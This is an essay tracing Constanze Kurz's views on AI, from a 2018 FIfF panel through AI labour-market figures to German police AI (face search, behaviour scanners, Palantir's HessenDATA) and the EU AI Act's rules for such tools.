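In a talk printed in FIfF-Kommunikation's *Brave New World* (2019), the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff described how companies' knowledge of people can limit what those people can do. Websites try out small design changes, measure how users react before they have time to reflect, and group together those who react similarly. Companies first used such profiles to choose advertisements. Mühlhoff argued that the business was moving to risk management, where an insurer sets an individual price or an employer screens out applicants because people with similar data proved to be bad risks. He said that older credit scores, by contrast, judged people by their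 own past. This overstates the difference, since credit agencies have long compared customers with one another, but the range of data used and decisions based on it has certainly grown.

Many people would reply that they agreed to the exchange and benefited from it. Evgeny Morozov's essay in the same volume lends this reply some support. In Augstein's summary, Morozov describes free or very cheap digital services as a kind of private welfare system on which people and impoverished cities have come to rely. Mühlhoff answered that consent covers only the person who gives it, and that even someone with nothing to hide supplies data that companies use to identify others as ill, unstable or expensive. If that is right, better consent forms cannot solve the problem, and the law has to restrict what companies may do with the profiles.

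Kreye, who reviewed the volume, credited Yvonne Hofstetter and Saskia Sassen with technically informed arguments and called Kurz and Morozov "politically outspoken". This division is strange because Kurz is a computer scientist and Sassen a sociologist.

### The panel on AI, autumn 2018

Mühlhoff gave his talk at the 2018 conference of the computer scientists' association FIfF, where Kurz chaired a panel on the theoretical limits of AI, its practical possibilities and the political debate about it. Her guests were Aljoscha Burchardt, a computational linguist at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), and Karen Ullrich, a doctoral student in machine learning at the University of Amsterdam. The day before, Burchardt had attended the first meeting of a new Bundestag commission on AI, made up of 19 members of parliament and 19 experts. The liberal FDP had nominated him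 to the commission. The three talked more about money and power than about theoretical limits.

Kurz mostly asked questions, but her own views are evident. She called AI a topic of hype and thought the financial incentives behind the systems would be decisive for their development. The German debate seemed to her to be driven by fear, fed first by American examples and then by even creepier Chinese ones, and she asked whether it still reflected what researchers were doing. She also criticized the government's strategy paper, which came from the research and economics ministries and read, she said, as if they were afraid of missing a train. It did not mention discrimination or decisions made without people's knowledge, which filled the newspapers. She asked whether the commission would discuss military research at all, and Burchardt could not tell her.

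Burchardt thought the public's fears were far removed from the work done in the laboratory. People in his group were trying to raise the precision of software that finds names in texts, meaning the share of marked words that are names, from 70% to perhaps 80%. For this, student assistants had to label 80,000 documents by hand. Colleagues in robotics were trying to get a robot to hand somebody an object without dropping it. He believed machine learning was making the easy gains, and hoped Germany could compete with a more transparent approach that needed less data and built human knowledge into the machine.

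Ullrich was more worried about who owned the technology. She said that companies such as Google, Facebook and Nvidia had been competing with China for talent and patents since 2012, and that big companies paid her colleagues five to ten times as much as a university. She thought software would soon replace people in tasks that only required perceiving or understanding something. Speech recognition worked, so companies could get rid of call centres. Robots were less advanced, as a robot arm could only just build a tower of blocks.

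Kurz ended by calling the sums the government proposed "silly" and a drop in the ocean, and pointed out that American technology companies also paid for much university research in Europe. Her and Ullrich's concern about concentration has proved justified. In December 2026 the strongest public models come from three American companies, the best models that anyone can download are Chinese, and the German alternative Burchardt hoped for has not caught up with either.

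### The forecasts and the figures of late 2026

The FAZ's business journalists were calmer than Kurz and Rieger. On 5 April 2019 Georg Giersberg wrote in the magazine F.A.Z. Woche that robots were no match for human intelligence, "not now and not in the foreseeable future", in an article reprinted in FAZ's *Arbeit der Zukunft* (2019). His experts included a software entrepreneur, an account manager at Microsoft and a trade association for the digital economy, all of whom stood to benefit if customers were not afraid of AI. The entrepreneur, Chris Boos, argued that AI imitates only the part of intelligence that runs on electrical signals, and that scientists have not yet fully explored, let alone reproduced, the large part that depends on chemical processes. But software need not reproduce the brain's chemistry to do an office job, just as a combine harvester need not imitate a farmhand's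 muscles to bring in a crop.

Giersberg's better evidence came from the Austrian steelmaker Voestalpine, which rolled wire from 400 kinds of steel in 55 sizes along 11 possible routes, giving up to 242,000 combinations. Even with 2,000 sensors on a rolling line, the managers first had to collect enough data for software to find reliable patterns. This was a fair description of industrial AI in 2019, but a weak basis for claims about the foreseeable future.

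In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which measures part of the question. They gave AI agents freelance projects of the kind that clients pay professionals for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%.

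That made Giersberg's sentence out of date within eight years of its publication, at least for work done at a computer. Burchardt's picture of a field advancing slowly, one labelled document at a time, is also out of date, since a general language model can now pick out names by following a written instruction. Kurz and Rieger were right to include mental work, but they too underestimated the machines by expecting many narrow programs. A single model now completes whole projects of very different kinds. The index does not cover bakeries, warehouses or building sites, so it does not test Ullrich's caution about robots.

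Employment has changed much less. *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, published by Fortune in December 2026, reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers normally lay off more than 1.5 million people a month. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, as HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, although hiring had stalled. Goldman's count could be too high, because blaming AI for layoffs looks better than blaming falling sales, or too low, because it misses companies that stop hiring instead of laying people off.

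These figures do not support the expectation of an upheaval like the one in farming, but faster. They do fit some narrower claims. Goldman thinks AI is reducing employment in customer service, as Ullrich's remark about call centres implied, and in marketing, graphic design and parts of the technology industry. It also estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, which recalls the cotton gin, although designers who lose their jobs will rarely become electricians.

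Time may explain part of the gap between ability and employment. When an agent succeeds at two projects in five, someone still has to identify which two, and most of the improvement is only a year old. *Das knappe Gut Arbeit* ("Labour, the scarce good"), a German book on the labour market, offers a more lasting explanation. It argues that forecasters overrate technology and underrate the variety in human work, and that automation takes over parts of jobs but seldom whole occupations. Even if total employment falls in the coming decades, the supply of workers will probably shrink faster. For an ageing country like Germany, this is a serious objection to *Arbeitsfrei*, and American unemployment figures cannot settle it. The objection is weaker where companies redesign the process around the machine, as the millers and bakers did.

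Unemployment rates also can't show whether Kurz and Rieger were right about the quality of the work that remains, because a translator who now corrects a machine's drafts for half the former fee still counts as employed.

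## Police AI and the EU AI Act: Kurz's work since the column ended

Since her column in the conservative FAZ ended in 2019, Kurz has published mainly on netzpolitik.org, which is funded by donations and carries no advertising. Its readers probably need less persuading than those of the FAZ did. In July 2026 Kurz (2026) reported in *„Keine lästige Pflicht, sondern historische Errungenschaft“* ("Not a tiresome duty but a historic achievement") that more than a hundred organisations opposed the federal coalition's plan to cut back freedom of information in the name of reducing bureaucracy. Three months later Biselli and Kurz (2026) presented research in *Palantirs Geschäfte in Europa* ("Palantir's business in Europe") on the government contracts of Palantir, an American company whose software merges and analyses large databases. European armed forces, police forces and health services use its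 products, but many countries are looking for alternatives because they worry about dependence, security and democracy.

In 2023 Kurz gave a keynote at re:publica, a Berlin conference on digital society, ten years after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American and British mass surveillance. According to re:publica's *#rp23 keynote speaker Constanze Kurz* (2023), she was to review the scandals and then ask what had become of the intelligence services and their "piles of data". On 17 October 2026 she spoke to Jugend hackt, a programme for young people who write software. Her talk was called "Anonymity 404", an allusion to the error code for a web page that no longer exists.

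Kurz is a named author of one of the CCC's statements on police AI, a long submission to the Federal Constitutional Court. Colleagues signed others, and some are unsigned. Most of the statements concern face searches, behaviour scanners and the automated analysis of combined police databases.

### Face searches

A face search begins with a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a surveillance camera or a witness's phone. The BKA already compares such pictures with the photographs in a national police database. According to Hahn (2025), in *Automatisierte Gesichtserkennung in der Strafverfolgung*, a legal dissertation on facial recognition in criminal investigations, the software returns a list of candidates, experts compare the faces, and investigators follow up any likely match. A face is sometimes the only lead, and there is too much footage to search by eye. But Hahn found no evaluation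 of how well the BKA's system performs or of the investigations that relied on it.

The expert check is hard because the software picks out the strangers who look most like the suspect. Hahn discusses six people in the United States whom police arrested after a false match. The causes included software errors, careless checking, and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's result more than a colleague's.

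Federal bills would extend the search to pictures on the internet. A joint statement by several associations, *Gemeinsame Stellungnahme im Rahmen der Verbändebeteiligung zu den Gesetzentwürfen* (2026), compares the planned tool with PimEyes, a commercial website that uses one photograph of a person to find other photographs of them. The search would extend beyond the people in the police database, with whom the authorities have had dealings, to anyone whose friends have posted a party photo of them. Because no software can search the whole web afresh for each query, somebody would have to collect the faces and convert them into numbers beforehand.

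The German Informatics Society (GI), of which Kurz is a fellow, rejected the plans, judging that they would deliver neither reliable results nor any added value for investigators (GI, 2025). The claim that they would add no value goes too far. In 2023 a journalist used PimEyes to find recent photographs of Daniela Klette, whom the police had sought for decades as a suspected member of the Red Army Faction, months before officers arrested her in Berlin. An internet search can clearly be useful, so the harder question is whether that justifies a database of almost everybody.

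### Behaviour scanners

A behaviour scanner analyses live video from streets and squares. It estimates where people's heads, arms and legs are, follows them from frame to frame, and compares their movements with patterns that somebody has defined as suspicious. An officer in a control room receives an alarm with the matching pictures and decides whether to send a patrol. Supporters can present the system as milder than facial recognition, because it does not need to identify people by name, and as a help to officers who cannot watch dozens of screens at once.

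The announcement of Kurz's October talk in *Anonymität 404* (Kurz, 2026) gives "aimless walking about" and "repeated appearance" as examples of behaviour that can trigger an alarm. Both are legal. Software cannot detect whether a person has an aim, so its makers have to substitute something measurable, such as passing the same camera several times in ten minutes. That rule might flag a drug dealer, but it would also flag a lost tourist, someone waiting for a late friend, and a homeless person with nowhere else to go. As with face recognition, the harmless cases vastly outnumber the ones the police are looking for.

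Violence is easier to define, but the software can still misidentify it. Tino Melzer, Thuringia's data protection commissioner, told the state parliament in August 2026 that it could mistake a hug for a blow (Schwarzbeck, 2026, *„Haben, haben, haben“*, netzpolitik.org). Police in Mannheim have been testing this kind of software since 2018. Eight years should be enough to measure how many fights it detects and how many hugs it wrongly reports as violence, but no such figures from the trial appear to have been published.

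### One database out of many

Automated data analysis software combines records from separate police systems in a new database and calculates links between people, groups, organisations and objects. An officer who searches the database sees connections that no single file contained, for instance that a witness to one burglary once borrowed a car from a suspect in another.

On 16 February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled Hesse's and Hamburg's provisions on such analysis unconstitutional. It demanded high thresholds, such as a sufficiently concrete danger, before the police may use such an intrusive tool. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts* ("The analysis forgets nothing"), explain that the judges treated the analysis as a serious interference with fundamental rights in itself, separate from the collection of the data. The judges also showed lawmakers how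 to make the interference less severe, above all by limiting which data are analysed. Bergemann and Kinz find it incomprehensible that lawmakers have made so little use of this guidance.

Hesse rewrote its law and in December 2024 lifted restrictions on the use of AI. When the court took up the new version, the CCC submitted a statement by Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx (2026), *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse*, dated 27 March 2026. It is the fullest recent account of Kurz's views on police AI, though she wrote it with two others.

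The Hessian police use a version of Palantir's program Gotham called HessenDATA. Case files, telecommunications data, the contents of seized devices and information from other authorities may all go into it. The only data sources the law excludes are the bugging of homes and state trojans with access to a whole device. Psychiatric hospitals must now tell the police before releasing certain patients held as a danger to others, and that information can also enter the analysis. According to journalists cited in the statement, the police did not reduce the data after the 2023 ruling, but only hid some of the results from the 2,000 officers who use the system.

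Kurz and her co-authors' strongest objection is that the law does not define the software. It leaves open how the program weighs a link, how strong a link must be to count as a hit, and whether the system continues to learn, so two fundamentally different programs could both comply. The manufacturer's updates can also change how the system affects people's rights without a new decision by parliament. An inspection does not solve this. Bavaria paid a research institute €430,000 to examine its version of the software, but the institute examined it only once and did not estimate how often it produces false reports. The Hessian law requires the police to log who used the program, but not which personal data the program combined.

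In 2011 the CCC had the state trojan's program files and could demonstrate what the trojan did. It has no copy of HessenDATA, because Palantir treats its inner workings as a trade secret, so Kurz and colleagues argue from the wording of the law, the company's advertising and press reports. These sources are enough to show that the law permits too much, but not what the software does. In particular, the passages on AI training describe what could happen to police data, without evidence that it has happened.

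In the statement, the authors also infer too much from one number. Officers use HessenDATA about 15,000 times a year, or 60 times per working day, and the authors conclude that it has become an everyday tool and is not limited to serious dangers. Spread over 2,000 officers, that is seven or eight searches each per year. The regular reports to parliament that the authors demand would show how serious the cases were, which neither figure does.

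They also want analysis only when there is a specific reason, stricter limits on the data, and the exclusion of psychiatric patients. If such analysis can be constitutional at all, they write, the police should have to use independent open-source software that they can inspect and change themselves. A senior Hessian police official has warned of a "large capability gap" without Palantir. The statement takes this as confirmation of how dependent the force has become, but the warning is also an argument against switching quickly. The statement ends by asking for an account of all state surveillance taken together, as Kurz did in her 2007 paper on data retention.

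### Thuringia and Schleswig-Holstein

*KI für alle* ("AI for everyone") (Jennissen, 2026) describes a wave of federal and state police bills that rely on AI throughout. Saxony's parliament passed one such bill on 24 June 2026 with the votes of the CDU, the SPD and the left-populist BSW (Pitz, 2026, *Landtag ermöglicht massive Überwachung in Sachsen*).

The Thuringian bill contains all three tools. If a behaviour scanner raises an alarm and an officer confirms it, the software may follow the person automatically from camera to camera. Melzer expected officers to skip this check regularly in confusing situations, when mistakes are most likely. He wanted parliament to delete the provision. He summed up the approach to data analysis as "have, have, have – and then see what happens".

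In its explanation of the bill, published by the Thüringer Landtag (the state parliament), the government notes that the two previous amendments were narrow, because the 2018 amendment mostly implemented EU data protection rules and the 2022 amendment only allowed body cameras. That is a reason to update the law, but it does not show that a behaviour scanner works.

The CCC submitted its objections jointly with three local hackspaces (workshops run by hobbyists). According to Schwarzbeck's *„Verfassungsrechtlich ist das nicht tragbar“* ("Constitutionally, this is untenable") (2026), the club argued that merging so many databases was an especially severe interference, and that the bill described the danger required too vaguely to satisfy the 2023 ruling. On 26 August the club published *Polizeigesetz* (2026), in whose full title it accuses Thuringia of reaching deep into the surveillance toolbox.

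Other critics raised points that the court had not settled. The privacy association Digitalcourage warned of a self-fulfilling prophecy in which the police check more people where the software flags danger, find more offences there as a result, and take this as proof that the software was right. In its own statement, Digitalcourage (2026) added that the far-right AfD was polling at 39% in Thuringia and might inherit the tools.

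Schwarzbeck's survey of the objections is biased, since only half of the 32 people and organisations that had submitted opinions sent him theirs. But the critics included the state's police union as well as activists. Schwarzbeck (2026) reported in *Polizeigewerkschaft kritisiert Polizeigesetz* that the union also asked for clear limits on the AI powers. The government has no majority and needs votes from either the AfD or the Left Party. The Left Party has refused to support the bill as it stands and has threatened to challenge it in court.

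In Schleswig-Holstein the CDU governs with the Greens, a party that has often opposed surveillance. Their bill, too, provides for behaviour scanners and face recognition. In July 2026 the coalition added armed drones, easier covert filming and eavesdropping, and AI cameras to catch drivers who use their phones, according to *Schwarz-Grün will dich beim Autofahren filmen* (Schwarzbeck, 2026). The cameras have the most tangible purpose of these measures, because distracted drivers kill people and roadside officers notice few of them. However, the cameras have to film every driver to find the ones using their phones. In an interview with Geißlinger (2026), *Grünen-Politiker über Polizeigesetzpläne*, the Green politician Jan Kürschner admitted that fierce criticism from his own party had affected him.

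The Chaos Computer Club (CCC) joined the critics on 7 December, when the state parliament was debating the bill. Its statement, *CCC nimmt Stellung zu geplantem Überwachungsbündel für die Polizei Schleswig-Holsteins* (2026), called the bill a dangerous catalogue of new surveillance powers.

### What the AI Act bans and what it leaves to Germany

The EU's AI Act limits all these laws. Article 5 lists banned practices. Other uses that can seriously harm people count as "high-risk" and are legal if providers and users meet duties such as testing for accuracy, keeping logs and ensuring human oversight.

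| Police use of AI | Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying people live in public places | Ban with exceptions | February 2025 |
| Building a face database by indiscriminate scraping of the internet or camera footage | Ban | February 2025 |
| Predicting from a personality profile alone that someone will commit a crime | Ban | February 2025 |
| Identifying people later, from recordings | High-risk | December 2027 |
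| Profiling people during an investigation | High-risk | December 2027 |

The exceptions allow police to use live identification to find missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to locate suspects in listed serious crimes. A court or independent authority normally has to approve each use in advance. The exceptions apply only in member states that have passed a law adopting them, and a state may adopt only some of them or none.

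The rules for recordings are looser, though it makes little difference to a demonstrator whether police identify them on the spot or from a video the next morning. Police searching for a known suspect need approval within 48 hours, but they need none to identify an unknown suspect for the first time based on verifiable facts about the offence. This exemption covers the typical face search. Hahn notes that the Act gives the people affected hardly any rights and does not require the authorities to notify them.

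The ban on scraping is the biggest obstacle to the planned internet search, which can hardly work without a stored collection of faces. A behaviour scanner falls outside the ban on live identification as long as it does not identify anyone. Software that follows one person across many cameras is harder to classify, because it may have to recognise their body or gait.

The Act leaves member states room to set stricter rules, and the CCC called on Germany to do so. In June 2024, weeks after EU governments gave the Act final approval, a Bundestag committee held a hearing on changes to the Federal Data Protection Act. In *CCC calls for ban on biometric surveillance in public spaces* (2024), the club said that police were increasingly using biometric surveillance systems improperly and without a legal basis. Its written statement, Marx and Neumann (2024), *Private Daten schützen* ("Protecting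 private data"), also dealt with fines against public authorities. Kurz did not sign it. The club later joined AlgorithmWatch, Amnesty International and others in a statement opposing the federal plans for data analysis. The Humanistische Union, a civil rights association, quoted an expert's warning that people cannot foresee which traces an AI will find suspicious, and may therefore avoid demonstrations or hesitate to report a crime.

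In their submission of March 2026, Kurz and her co-authors argue that HessenDATA is a high-risk system under the Act if it uses AI, not least because it affects so many people. They also argue that the law should state whether the police or Palantir must fulfil the resulting duties. Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* ("The new DNA of police law"), agrees that such tools usually count as high-risk. However, the Act classifies systems by purpose, not by the number of people affected. The European Commission's 2021 draft expressly listed software that searches large datasets for hidden relationships, but the final text does not, so a tool like HessenDATA has to qualify on other grounds, most plausibly because it profiles people. Kurz and her co-authors' suggestion that speculative searches might be a banned practice is weaker, since Article 5 contains no such ban.

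Even if the classification is right, it has little effect for now. The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply to police systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products, such as machinery, from August 2028. The bans remain in force, but the approval rule for searches in recordings was postponed with the other high-risk duties.

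Public authorities may have even longer to adapt older systems. Under the 2024 text, they have until August 2030 for high-risk systems already in use, unless a significant design change brings the duties forward. Kurz and her co-authors asked the court who decides whether an update is a substantial change, and by what criteria. The date for HessenDATA could depend on the answer.
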